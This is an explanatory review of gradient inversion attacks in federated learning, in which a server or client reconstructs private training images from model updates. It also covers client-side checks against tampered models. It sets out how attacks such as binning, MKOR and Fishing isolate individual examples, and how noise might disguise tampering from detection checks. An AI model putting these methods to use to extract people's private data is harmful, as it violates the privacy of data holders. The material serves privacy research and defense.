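# Client-side checks against data reconstruction in federated learning, and attacks that adapt to them

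## How a server can recover training data from gradients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. A server sends the current model to devices or institutions, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only a model update, and the server merges the updates into an improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were thinking of phones, which hold many private photographs and typed messages. Hospitals and financial firms have similar reasons to use federated learning.

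The privacy argument depends on an update carrying much less information than the data behind it. McMahan and colleagues made this argument but noted in a footnote that for some simple language models, the update reveals exactly which words a person has typed. Later work showed that a server can, under some conditions, recover whole images and sentences by studying the updates, and can recover more if it alters the model before sending it out. Researchers call this kind of recovery a gradient inversion attack. One defense is for the client to inspect the model before sending back an update, but researchers disagree about how well that works.

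### One round of training

A neural network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. The gradient consists of the rates at which the loss changes with each weight, so moving the weights a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

In each round, the server picks some clients and sends them the current weights W. Under FedSGD, a client computes the average gradient over one batch of its examples and returns it. The server averages the clients' gradients to get g and replaces W with W − ηg, where η is a small step size.

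Under FedAvg, the client takes the gradient steps itself. It splits its data into batches, updates its copy of the weights after each batch, passes through the data several times, and then reports the new weights (or their difference from the old ones). A client with 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes takes 300 steps before the server receives anything. The server then averages the returned weights, usually counting clients with more data more heavily. McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg to save communication, and they reported needing 10 to 100 times fewer rounds. FedAvg also makes reconstruction harder as a side effect.

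### The leak in a single neuron

Consider one neuron in a fully connected layer, a layer in which every neuron receives every input number. The neuron computes z = w·x + b, where x is the input, w the neuron's weights and b a constant called the bias. Write L for the loss and δ for ∂L/∂z, the sensitivity of the loss to this neuron's value. Since z changes with w at rate x and with b at rate 1, the chain rule gives

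∂L/∂w = δx and ∂L/∂b = δ.

The client sends both the weight gradient and the bias gradient. The server can divide the first by the second, which cancels δ and leaves x. If this is the first layer of the network, x is the training example itself, so the server recovers it exactly as long as δ is not zero.

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, credit the observation to earlier work by Phong and colleagues. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, proved that it holds for a single input to any fully connected layer, regardless of the rest of the network. The observation also explains the footnote about typed words, because if x records which words occur in a message, δx can be non-zero only at those words.

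A batch blurs this. The client adds up the contributions of all its examples, so the division now gives

(δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + …) / (δ₁ + δ₂ + …),

a weighted average of the inputs. Take two inputs, (2, 4) and (6, 0), each with δ = 0.5. The ratio is (4, 2), which is neither of them. Now let the second δ fall to 0.005. The ratio becomes about (2.04, 3.96), and the server has very nearly read off the first input. This is why so many attacks try to make one example dominate the batch. (The "average" can also land far from both inputs, because sensitivities may differ in sign. With δ values of 0.5 and −0.25 the same two inputs give (−2, 8).)

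Sometimes one example dominates a neuron's gradient by chance. Many networks pass z through a ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise. When z is negative, δ is zero and the example contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one example in the batch activates a neuron, the server can therefore recover that example exactly. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, showed that the server can use one recovered example to recover others without any tampering. The server computes the recovered example's share of the gradient on its own copy of the model and subtracts it. If that example and one other activated a neuron, only the other's contribution remains, so the server can recover it too, and the process repeats.

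The attack recovered an average of about 95% of the examples in batches of 128 photographs from ImageNet. This fell to 17.5% in batches of 256, and for handwritten digits from MNIST it was under 2% even in batches of 128. The tests favored the attacker by using FedSGD, random starting weights, and a two-layer network with a fully connected first layer. Still, the common advice that large batches protect the client clearly depends on the data and the network, and the batch size that counts as large has risen.

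### Searching for inputs that reproduce a gradient

Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and end with fully connected layers. In those final layers, the division returns a processed summary of the picture instead of the picture, so attackers turned to search to recover the original.

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start from random noise x′ and a random label y′, compute the gradient that this dummy pair would produce, and adjust the pair to shrink the gap:

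minimise ‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖² over x′ and y′,

where g is now the gradient that the client sent. They recovered near-exact images, and readable sentences from a language model, using networks with random weights. Geiping and colleagues changed the objective. They compared only the directions of the two gradients, through cosine similarity, and added a penalty on noisy-looking images. This gave recognisable ImageNet pictures from a trained network of 152 layers, although how much leaked varied a lot from picture to picture.

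Large batches usually defeat the search, most obviously because there are more values to recover. A batch of 64 colour images at 224 by 224 pixels has about 9.6 million unknown values, and the server must find them all from one averaged gradient. Zhu and colleagues add that a batch of N examples can be arranged in N! orders that all give the same gradient (40,320 for a batch of eight), which leaves the search without a clear direction. Boenisch and colleagues note that quite different batches can also produce nearly identical gradients, so the server may match the gradient perfectly and still recover the wrong data.

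In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. The proof assumes a strongly convex objective, which neural networks do not have, so their experiments are better evidence than the theorem. In those experiments, reconstruction quality fell as batches grew. It also fell when the model was already trained or when a batch held many examples of one class, because the gradients of different examples are then similar.

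Even a large batch can leak some recognisable images. Geiping and colleagues could recognise only a few from a batch of 100 small images. New passive methods are still designed to overcome the obstacle of batch size. *ARES* (2026) describes the contributions of different examples as entangled in the gradient, and *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) tries to separate them by using the fact that a fully connected layer's gradient is a linear combination of its inputs.

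FedAvg also makes reconstruction harder, because the client takes many local steps and the server has only the weights from before and after them. The server must estimate the intermediate weights at which the client computed its later gradients.

### Passive and active servers

A passive server, which follows the protocol and only reads the updates, can carry out all the attacks described so far. Papers often call such a server "honest-but-curious". An active server alters the model before sending it to clients. It chooses the weights of this tampered model so that a client following the protocol reveals more about its data than it otherwise would.

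In the worked example, the active server tries to push every δ except one towards zero. The batch gradient is then close to the gradient of a single example, so a batch of several hundred offers little more protection than a batch of one. The server can set the weights by explicit rules (a hand-built attack) or find them by optimization (a trained attack). Training often relies on auxiliary data, meaning data that resembles the client's.

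In a 2020 appendix, Geiping and colleagues anticipated attacks in which the server trains the model's weights to make reconstruction easier. They expected such weights to be hard for a user to detect, but also to take a great deal of computation to produce. SEER and Geminio, two attacks of this kind published in 2024 and 2025, have since removed most of the doubt about feasibility, but researchers still dispute whether users can detect them.

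Boenisch and colleagues point out that an active server can send a tampered model to a few chosen clients in a few chosen rounds and send the ordinary model to the rest. The shared model keeps improving, and clients outside the target group see no sign of the attack.

The attacker may also be another client. *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a client that submits poisoned updates to raise the shared model's loss on one class. When honest clients train on the poisoned model, examples of that class dominate the combined update, and the attacker reconstructs them from it. The method recovered examples at a batch size of 32 without control of the server. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) study a similar attacker in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* and find that some standard defences, when misapplied, improved the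 quality of the reconstructed images by 10–15%. They consider a fully compromised server somewhat unrealistic, since operators usually run servers in controlled environments. For a client inspecting an incoming model, it matters less than it might seem whether the attacker is the server or another client, because an honest server can pass on a harmful model.

### What the client can see

*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) describes what a client can use to detect an attack. The client knows the architecture, which the participants agree on in advance. It can read every weight it receives, run the model on its own data, and examine the resulting losses and gradients before sending anything. The paper also assumes that the client keeps the model it trained in the last round it joined, which requires storing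 one extra copy. That earlier model serves as a trusted baseline, which a client that joins only once does not have.

The client can compute the loss and gradient of each example separately, whereas the server receives only the average gradient or the final weights. But the client cannot see how the server produced the weights it sent, what auxiliary data it used, or whether it holds a secret decoder, a second network trained to turn gradients back into images. The client also cannot see the models that other clients received, so it cannot tell by itself whether the server has singled it out.

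Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many clients' updates. If 100 clients each use a batch of 64, that sum combines contributions from 6,400 examples. Boenisch and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which the server bypasses this protection by sending different models to different clients, so secure aggregation alone does not guarantee privacy against an active server.

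A batch normalization layer rescales each internal value using the mean and spread of that value across the current batch, so one example's output depends on the other examples in the batch. Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that SEER needs this dependence to single out one example. They also argue that many federated systems avoid such layers.

### Measuring attacks and checks

Papers on these attacks often use two measures of reconstruction quality. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares two images pixel by pixel. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals −10 log₁₀(MSE) decibels, where MSE is the mean squared difference. A higher PSNR is better for the attacker. At 20 decibels, the typical error is a tenth of the full brightness range, and each further 10 decibels divides the MSE by 10. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) approximates human judgement by comparing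 an image-recognition network's internal responses to the two images. A lower LPIPS means the images are more alike.

Neither number is enough to determine whether privacy has been lost. Geiping and colleagues averaged 19.8 decibels against an untrained network and 14.0 against a trained one, but judged the images recovered from the trained network to be visually better. Averages also hide the few clear images in a batch of mostly poor reconstructions.

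With that caution, the scores give a sense of how FedAvg affects a passive attack. Guo and colleagues tested Geiping and colleagues' method on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images, with up to five local passes. PSNR stayed between 11.5 and 15.2 decibels even when the server knew the client's training settings. Geiping and colleagues had earlier found that 100 local steps did not impair reconstruction, but they used a single image and an untrained network, so the later result is a better guide to ordinary use.

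Judging a check also requires two numbers, its detection rate (the share of tampered models it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of legitimate models it flags). A high detection rate means little if the false-alarm rate is unknown. If one model in a thousand is tampered with, a check with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate will catch 95 of the 100 tampered models in a set of 100,000, but it will also raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real.

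Both rates also depend on the attacker. An adaptive attacker knows the client's check and designs the attack to pass it. A check that catches every published attack may still miss an adaptive one, because the published attackers may not have known about the check. A fair test would let the attacker adapt to the check and then measure whether the reconstructed data is still usable.

### Three views of the problem

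Wang and Li argue that a server that tampers with the model cannot both reconstruct data well and stay hidden, especially under FedAvg and with modern alternatives to batch normalization. Carletti and colleagues support this view with lightweight checks that they report are effective against four recent attacks. *TIGER* (2026) makes the weaker claim that active attacks may be detectable where clients can audit the model. How well detection will work against future attacks depends largely on whether the traces come from the leak itself or only from the way attackers have built their models so far.

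Designers of trained attacks, however, conclude that a server can train around any known check. The server can usually compute the same check as the client, at least approximately, on auxiliary data, and can then add passing it to the attack's training objective. They therefore expect each published check to lead to new attacks trained to pass it.

The remaining view is that clients should prevent leakage instead of looking for tampering. Geiping and colleagues concluded that provable differential privacy was the only way to guarantee security. Differential privacy limits each example's influence on the update and adds random noise, so that the output would be almost equally likely with or without any one example. This reduces the model's accuracy. Guo and colleagues recommend measures that reduce accuracy less, such as larger batches and several local steps, and keep inspection of the received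 model as an additional layer. Unlike detection, prevention can also protect against a passive server, which sends an unaltered model and so leaves no tampering to detect.

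## The case that tampering shows in the model's weights

The earliest a client can catch a tampered model is before training on it, when refusing it means missing only one round. Wang and Li (June 2025) and Carletti and colleagues (November 2025) both argue that inspection at this stage exposes hand-built attacks. To make a batch gradient separate cleanly into individual examples, an attacker has to give the network a structure that ordinary training almost never produces.

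### Inserted layers and pass-through filters

Image networks put their fully connected layers last, where dividing the gradients recovers only processed features. Early attackers therefore added a fully connected layer at the front, where the input is the image itself. The 2022 attack Robbing the Fed inserts two fully connected layers there, and a later attack, LOKI, also adds customised convolutional filters.

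Wang and Li point out that ordinary software already blocks a server from adding a layer this way. A client normally builds the agreed network from its own code and then loads the server's weights into it. If the server sends weights for a layer that the client's network lacks, the standard loading functions in PyTorch and TensorFlow either stop with an error or ignore the extra weights. Either way, the added layer never runs, even if the client isn't looking for an attack. This protection depends on the client having its own copy of the architecture. A client that runs whatever network definition the server supplies would load the extra layer without an error, so it would have to compare that definition with the agreed one itself.

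An attacker can also keep the same list of layers and make the convolutional layers pass the picture through unchanged. A 3 by 3 filter with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere does this by copying each pixel and ignoring its neighbours. Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, note that the attacker would have to change about 98% of the weights in ResNet-18, a common image network. They propose a test on the first convolutional layer that divides each filter's largest absolute weight by the sum of the absolute values of its other weights. A pure copying filter scores infinity, and a filter with nine equal weights scores 1/8.

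The paper that introduces SEER, a trained attack, reports scores for 12 networks. All 12 scored below 0.3, so a filter that copies its input would be obvious. However, four of them were tampered models produced by SEER, so a low score rules out only copying filters.

The Decepticons attack tampers with text models in an equivalent way. Attention layers in these models mix information between the words of a passage, which makes individual words hard to recover. The attack turns off this mixing by setting one group of attention weights (the queries) to zero and turning two others (the keys and values) into full or partial identity matrices, which have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Wang and Li suggest that clients inspect attention layers for these patterns, since a trained layer should look nothing like this. However, Wang and Li report measurements only for an image network, so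 the suggestion remains untested on text.

### Two attacks that keep the agreed architecture

Two later hand-built attacks use the fully connected layers in their usual place at the end of the network. Their designers expected clients to have trouble detecting either attack.

*Scale-MIA* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a binning attack in which every neuron of one layer has the same weight vector v and only the biases differ. Neuron r computes v·x − q_r before the ReLU, so it is active only when v·x exceeds the threshold q_r. Every entry of v is 1/d, where d is the number of inputs, so v·x is the average of the inputs. The attacker uses auxiliary data to place the thresholds so that an example's average is equally likely to fall between any two neighbouring thresholds.

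Suppose three neurons have thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a batch contains three examples whose averages are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three examples activate neuron 1, but only the examples at 0.5 and 0.7 activate neuron 2. The attacker also sets the next layer so that each example has the same sensitivity δ at every neuron it activates. Subtracting neuron 2's gradient from neuron 1's then cancels everything except the example at 0.3:

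(∂L/∂w₁ − ∂L/∂w₂) / (∂L/∂b₁ − ∂L/∂b₂) = δx / δ = x.

Two examples that fall between the same pair of thresholds are recovered as a blend, so the attacker needs more neurons than examples. Shi and colleagues recovered at least 70% of examples when the batch was smaller than half the number of neurons, and the relevant layer in an ImageNet classifier often has 4,096 neurons. The server turns the recovered features into images with a decoder trained on auxiliary data. In one comparison, they recovered about 85% of the images in batches of 256, at an average of 27 decibels. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because the thresholds separate examples regardless of which client they came from.

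*Maximum Knowledge Orthogonality Reconstruction with Gradients in Federated Learning* (Wang, Velipasalar and Gursoy, 2023) presents a paired-weight attack called MKOR. The attacker pairs the neurons and replaces the second neuron's weights and bias with the first's, multiplied by a negative number. For example, if the first neuron has weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5, and the multiplier is −0.5, the second has weights (−1, 0.5) and bias −0.25. The input (1, 1) gives 1.5 at the first neuron and −0.75 at the second. For any input, unless both values are zero, they have opposite signs, so one neuron of the pair is active.

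MKOR then arranges the later layers so that each pair connects almost exclusively to one class. If a batch contains a single picture of a dog, that picture supplies nearly all of the gradient at the "dog" pair, and the usual division recovers its features. Altered convolutional filters preserve enough detail about position for the server to rebuild a somewhat blurred picture. In a batch of 100 examples drawn at random from 100 equally likely classes, on average about 37 are the only member of their class. On CIFAR-100 batches with exactly one image per class, the reconstructions averaged 24 decibels.

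Wang and colleagues recommend that every client check whether a fully connected layer is unusually large, whether most weights in any layer are zero, and whether a few examples dominate the gradient. They say these checks catch all the earlier malicious-server attacks they discuss, and they designed their own attack, MKOR, to pass them. They add that MKOR hardly changes the mean and variance of the weights. A client that looks only at such summary statistics would probably miss MKOR. To detect it, the client would have to compare the neurons with one another.

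### Measuring the loss of diversity

Ordinary training starts neurons from different random weights and pushes them towards responding to different features. Carletti and colleagues observe that both attacks undo this, and they call the effect a collapse of neuron diversity. In the binning attack, all the neurons compute the same quantity and differ only in threshold, while in MKOR, one neuron of each pair is a rescaled copy of the other.

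Their Algorithm 1 tests for it in every fully connected layer. Write W for the layer's weight matrix, with one row wᵢ for each of its n neurons and one column for each of its d inputs. The client computes four scores:

- Neuron diversity is the average distance between two rows, D = Σ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ / (n(n − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j.
- Weight entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of weights in the i-th bar of a histogram. It is zero if all the weights fall in one bar, and 3 if they spread evenly over eight.
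- The rank ratio is R = rank(W) / min(n, d). The rank is the number of rows that remain after discarding every row that scaling and adding the others could reproduce.
- Bias regularity, B, gains one point if the biases are in sorted order and another if the gaps between them are constant to within a tolerance.

A single suspicious score is enough for the client to abandon the round. The paper gives three sets of thresholds:

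| The client flags the model if | Conservative | Standard | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D is below | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| H is below | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| R is below | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B is at least | 1 | 1 | 1 |

It gives no value for the tolerance in the bias score.

The published binning attack fails this test under almost any choice of thresholds. The rows of its weight matrix are identical, so D is zero. The weights all have the same value, so H is also zero. The matrix has rank 1, so R is about 0.0002 in a layer with 4,096 neurons and at least as many inputs.

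The bias score adds little. The order of the neurons within a layer doesn't affect what the network computes, so an attacker need not keep the biases sorted. The formula as printed tests for increasing biases, but the binning rule produces decreasing ones. The accompanying text refers only to "perfectly sorted" biases, so the intended test probably covers both directions. Thresholds placed at equal probabilities are also not usually equally spaced.

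MKOR is harder to detect from the weights than Carletti and colleagues' description suggests. They describe the attack as pairing all the neurons in a layer, which would halve the rank, but the rule that Wang and colleagues published pairs only 2N neurons, where N is the number of classes. In a layer of 4,096 neurons with 100 classes, that affects 200 rows and lowers the rank by about 100, so R is roughly 0.98 and passes even the aggressive threshold. With 1,000 classes, R falls to about 0.76, and the standard threshold catches it. D doesn't detect the pairs, because vectors pointing in opposite directions are far apart. The layer's entropy should hardly change, because the rescaled weights are about as varied as the originals.

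By this arithmetic, Algorithm 1 could miss MKOR in a wide layer with few classes. The client detected every MKOR model in the experiments, but the network was LeNet-5, which is much smaller. The reported rates are also for Algorithm 1 combined with two checks on the model's behaviour, and the paper does not break the results down by check. A more direct test for pairing would be to compute the cosine similarity of every two rows and look for values near −1.

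There are no separate false-alarm rates for Algorithm 1 either. Carletti and colleagues attribute the worst joint false-alarm rates mainly to their loss check, which suggests that Algorithm 1 seldom raises false alarms on the networks they tried. Some legitimate design choices could still trigger it. For instance, if a developer has rounded a model's weights to eight possible values to save memory, H cannot exceed 3.

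Algorithm 1 is fast and uses neither the client's data nor a trusted earlier model. On a data-centre GPU, it takes 0.16 seconds for ResNet-18 and 2.1 seconds for a small network with larger fully connected layers, but a phone would need longer. In *Geminio*, Shan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) object to checks that rely on a client's history, because the server usually chooses which clients take part and can pick first-time participants. This objection does not apply to Algorithm 1, which a client can run on the first model it receives.

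Hand-built tampering has continued to develop since Algorithm 1 appeared. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi propose active versions of their peeling attack, one that alters weights and two that manipulate biases. If the server changes only the biases, W stays the same, so D, H and R don't change and detection depends entirely on the bias score. The attack needs a fully connected first layer, which most image networks lack. The attack in *No More Guessing* (2026) also keeps the agreed architecture, needs no auxiliary data, and assumes that clients apply the received weights "without verification". That assumption is a good reason for clients to verify, and it leaves open how well the attack would work against a client that runs Algorithm 1.

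### A short trial run before training

Wang and Li propose a test based on how the weights change during a little training. When a client receives a model, it takes five gradient steps on 128 randomly chosen examples of its own, without sending anything to the server. After each step it records the mean, the standard deviation and the largest absolute value of the weights and biases in the layers that attackers usually alter. These are the first and last fully connected layers, the first convolutional layer and, in a text model, the first and last attention layers. For up to three batch normalization layers, it records the outputs instead, as a precaution against SEER.

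The client then compares each new value x with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the earlier ones by computing a z-score,

z = (x − μ) / σ.

If any score exceeds a preset threshold, the client skips the round. The whole procedure took 0.72 to 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card.

The z-scores here are far higher than 4, a value that would be remarkable in everyday statistics. This is probably because the client has only a few earlier values to compare with. If these are almost identical, σ is tiny and a modest change produces a huge score. For a ResNet-18 in ordinary training, the highest scores stayed below 4,000.

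Under the Fishing attack, which changes the final layer so that a chosen class dominates the gradient, the mean of that layer's biases scored 9.75 × 10¹⁰ after a single step, more than 20 million times the ordinary peak. A client could therefore catch the attack with a threshold almost anywhere between the two. But the standard deviation of the same layer's weights scored 2,160, within the ordinary range. The results list the same figures for the "first" and "last" fully connected layers, but ResNet-18 has only one such layer, so this is a single finding.

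Wang and Li describe the test as capable of defending against "the full spectrum of known gradient leakage attacks", but they tabulate scores only for Fishing, which the test clearly detects. Its performance against other attacks is conjecture. They give no score for SEER, even though the batch normalization measurements are meant to catch it. Their appendix explains how Fishing, Robbing the Fed, Decepticons and the attack by Boenisch and colleagues alter a network, but it contains no detection results. The paper also gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or numerical threshold. The ordinary peak of 4,000 comes from one network trained in one place, and federated training across clients with very different data might well produce higher peaks.

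Carletti and colleagues also criticise the fixed list of layers, because tampering in other layers would go unmeasured. Their own Algorithm 1 covers every fully connected layer but no convolutional ones. The two approaches could complement each other, and running both would still take only a few seconds.

### The size of the largest weight

A cruder test is to look for enormous weights. Shan and colleagues compared the largest parameter, in absolute value, of a clean model and of three tampered ones:

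| Model | Largest parameter |
| --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.35 |
| Geminio | 1.64 |
| GradFilt | 1,000 |
| Fishing | 2,772.89 |

GradFilt is a hand-built attack that amplifies all the examples of a chosen class. Geminio is a trained attack that lets whoever runs the server describe in words the kind of picture they want. Shan and colleagues conclude that a threshold might catch Fishing and GradFilt but would miss Geminio.

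The conclusion about the hand-built attacks is hard to dispute. The one about Geminio is less certain, because its largest parameter, 1.64, is nearly five times the clean value. Whether that is suspicious depends on how much the largest parameter varies among legitimate models, and the comparison includes only one. A client that had kept a trusted earlier model with a largest parameter of 0.35 might reasonably question a jump to 1.64 in the next round, but a new client would have nothing to compare it with. Even if large weights did reveal Geminio, they would be a much less dependable sign than the binning attack's repeated rows, because nothing in Geminio's objective requires large weights.

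None of these tests covers all the hand-built attacks. The binning attack sets each weight to 1/d, or about 0.002 for a layer with 512 inputs, so a search for large weights would miss it. Algorithm 1 should catch Fishing, because that attack, as Wang and Li describe it, sets all but one row of the final weight matrix to zero, which gives the matrix a rank of 1. Carletti and colleagues did not include Fishing in their experiments, so this result too is calculated rather than measured.

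### Disguising the pattern with noise

The obvious objection is that an attacker who knows the test can blur the pattern by adding small random numbers to the weights. Wang and colleagues suggested this for MKOR in 2023, two years before Algorithm 1, as a defense against "any potential pattern-based detection". The rank ratio looks especially vulnerable because even a tiny difference between two otherwise identical rows makes both count towards the rank. Unless the client ignores such small differences, random noise restores the full rank.

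Garov and colleagues reply that adding noise to the weights "would additionally worsen the results" of the attack. It is reasonable to expect some damage, because the subtraction in the binning attack isolates one example only if neighbouring neurons respond to all the others in the same way. If noise makes the neurons differ, each of the other examples can leave a small remainder, and in a large batch the remainders add up. But the remark was a brief prediction, without figures, about attacks that use pass-through filters, where other parts of the network already degrade the picture.

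MKOR provides a little evidence on the other side. Its published design already uses small random values in many places where a simpler version would have zeros, and it still reached an average of 24 decibels on CIFAR-100. The attack can evidently work with some noise, at least in those places. Wang and colleagues also report experiments with stronger noise, but the client adds that noise to the gradients as a defense, so they don't test what happens when an attacker adds noise to the weights.

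Nobody appears to have measured the effect of such noise against Algorithm 1. Carletti and colleagues ran the attacks using their designers' released code and original settings, and did not test added noise or an attacker who knew about the algorithm. Their perfect joint detection rates for hand-built attacks therefore apply only to attackers who did not try to evade it. Settling the question would require increasing the noise gradually and recording both the detection rate and the quality of the recovered images. If the images became useless before the scores returned to normal, Garov and colleagues would be right.

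The client could also make tampering harder to disguise by replacing the exact rank with a measure of how much of the variation in W a few directions account for. When the rows are near-copies, a little noise barely changes this measure or the cosine between two paired rows. The attacker would then need much more noise to pass, which makes the prediction of worse reconstructions considerably more plausible.

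## The case that a trained attack can hide from gradient checks

Tests on the weights work because an attacker who sets weights by rule leaves a regular pattern. A server that finds its weights by optimization may not leave one, so the client has to check something else, most obviously the gradient it is about to send. Garov and colleagues devised a check on that gradient, showed that it detects one of the strongest attacks of 2022, and then trained an attack that passes it.

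Garov and colleagues describe their 2024 ICLR paper as the first thorough study of client-side detection. Nearly all earlier papers on active attacks had raised the concern that clients might notice, but none had measured how easily. Some of those attacks, such as Robbing the Fed, extend the gradient division to large batches but need conspicuous layers or filters to do so. Others suppress the gradients of all examples but one, then run an ordinary search on what remains. Garov and colleagues argue that this suppression always shows in the gradients, even if an attacker disguises the weights that cause it.

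### How Fishing isolates one example

Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*, presented the best-known attack that works by suppression. Fishing changes only the network's final layer, which turns an image's features into one score per class. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities p. For a single example, the gradient that flows back from this layer to the rest of the network is

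Wᵀ(p − y),

where W is the layer's weight matrix, with one row per class, and y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Fishing sets every row of W to zero except the row w_c of a target class c. It also shifts the biases so that the model gives class c almost no probability. Only one row can now pass anything back, and the expression shrinks to

(p_c − y_c) w_c.

Because p_c is nearly 0, the factor p_c − y_c is close to −1 for a picture of the target class, where y_c is 1, and close to 0 for any other picture, where y_c is 0. Almost no gradient flows back from the other pictures. If p_c is 0.0001 for every picture, the factor is 9,999 times as large in magnitude for a target picture as for any other. Wen and colleagues prove that the server can make the update to the earlier layers arbitrarily close to the target class's contribution alone.

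This is enough if the batch contains one picture of the class. If it contains several, the server picks a single feature and a threshold, and sets the final layer so that only pictures below the threshold get a low probability for their true class. Suppose there are M pictures of the class and each has a 1/M chance of falling below the threshold. The chance that exactly one does so is

M × (1/M) × (1 − 1/M)^(M−1) = (1 − 1/M)^(M−1).

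The chance of isolating exactly one picture is 42% for four pictures and 39% for ten, and it falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of pictures grows. In a test on 100 simulated users, each with ten pictures of the target class, Fishing isolated exactly one picture 39% of the time. It caught none 35% of the time and a mixture of two or more the other 26%.

The server can choose the threshold without auxiliary data. Dividing the final layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the average features of the target class, so the server can learn the typical range from some clients and attack others. If the same few clients take part in every round, as in a group of hospitals, the server can instead adjust the threshold after each reply, roughly halving the number of remaining pictures each time. Wen and colleagues isolated one picture out of 256 after an average of eight rounds.

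Once the server has the gradient of a single picture, it can use any method that works on a batch of one. Wen and colleagues showed this with an existing attack on vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. On a slightly simplified network, the best reconstruction in each batch averaged 23.3 decibels at a batch size of one and 12.7 at a batch size of two. With Fishing added, the average was still 21.5 at a batch size of 256.

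Wen and colleagues also noted that a client could, in theory, inspect the gradient of every example and refuse to reply if one example's gradient dominated. They doubted that this check would be useful, because the same pattern also appears in ordinary models.

### Measuring how far one example dominates

Garov and colleagues turned the idea into a number, the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio or D-SNR. The client takes one layer at a time and computes the gradient of each example's loss with respect to that layer's weights. Let nᵢ be the norm (the length) of example i's gradient. The layer's score is the largest norm divided by the sum of all the others, and D-SNR is the highest score of any layer:

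D-SNR = max over layers of [ max nᵢ / (Σ nᵢ − max nᵢ) ].

If all four gradients in a batch of four have the same norm, the score is 1/3, the lowest possible for four examples. If the norms are 97, 1, 1 and 1, the score is 97/3, or about 32. If the last three norms are zero, the score is infinite, and Fishing in its original form always produces this result. For a batch of B examples, the lowest possible score is 1/(B − 1), so an evenly balanced batch of 64 scores about 0.016.

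D-SNR covers all convolutional and fully connected layers, which hold 98% of the weights in ResNet-18. Taking the maximum over layers makes it conservative, since an attacker who isolates an example in just one layer still gets a high score. The client doesn't need a trusted earlier model or a computationally heavy trial reconstruction. Wang and Li report that computing D-SNR takes less than a second, about as long as their own trial run.

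D-SNR adds up the norms of the individual gradients, but the server receives the sum of the gradients themselves, in which opposite contributions cancel. A low score therefore doesn't rule out that one example dominates the sum, although a high score guarantees it. Suppose three examples have gradients of 2, 2 and −2 for a layer with a single weight. The layer scores 0.5, the minimum for three examples, but the last two gradients cancel, so the server receives the gradient of the first.

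Garov and colleagues computed D-SNR for eight snapshots of a ResNet-18 in ordinary training, using random batches of 16, 32 and 64 images from CIFAR-10. They compared these with versions of Fishing that suppressed the other examples more or less strongly. Fishing recovered a recognisable picture only when D-SNR was unusually high. When they weakened the suppression enough to bring D-SNR within the ordinary range, the other examples blurred the gradient again and the reconstruction failed.

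The test for copying filters described earlier is a companion check called the transmission signal-to-noise ratio (T-SNR). A score above 1 means one input value counts for more than all the others in the filter's view combined. A client can compute T-SNR as soon as the model arrives because it uses the model's weights, but D-SNR uses gradients, so the client has to process its own data first.

### Vulnerability and malice

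Some honest models also had high D-SNR scores. Garov and colleagues give the example of overfitted models, which have learned their training examples too closely. Such a model has almost no loss on most of a client's batch, so most of the gradients are tiny. If 63 examples have gradient norms of 0.01 and the model gets the remaining one badly wrong, with a norm of 5, the score is 5/0.63, or about 7.9. The batch gradient is then very nearly the gradient of that one example, and a passive server could exploit it even though nobody has tampered with the model.

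Garov and colleagues therefore say that a high score should count as evidence of "*vulnerability*, and not necessarily *maliciousness*", and they call it desirable that the check flags these honest models. Carletti and colleagues list the same behaviour as a weakness, because they want to know whether the server has tampered with the model, which makes the overfitted model a false alarm. Both positions are reasonable. A client deciding whether to send a particular gradient should care about the leak, whatever caused it, but to decide whether to report the server or leave the federation, it needs to know the cause, which D-SNR cannot identify.

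Even for the narrower purpose, a client that skips every flagged round withholds the examples that dominate a gradient, which are often the ones the model has most to learn from. How much this harms training depends on how often ordinary training produces high scores. Garov and colleagues call such cases rare but do not give a false-alarm rate.

### What a practical attack would need

From these results Garov and colleagues drew up four requirements for an attack that could threaten a real deployment:

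- It works on realistic deep convolutional networks, with large batches, secure aggregation or both.
- It changes nothing except the weights. The server may not alter the architecture, send different models to different clients or add fake clients of its own.
- It does not rely on information that a server would not normally have, such as the labels in the client's batch or the averages inside its batch normalization layers.
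- Its design takes into account that clients may inspect both the weights and the gradients.

The requirements are in some respects stricter than a real attack would have to meet. A malicious server can send a tampered model to just a few chosen clients, as Boenisch and colleagues pointed out. But an attack that works without singling out clients is more worrying, because clients could not expose it by comparing their models.

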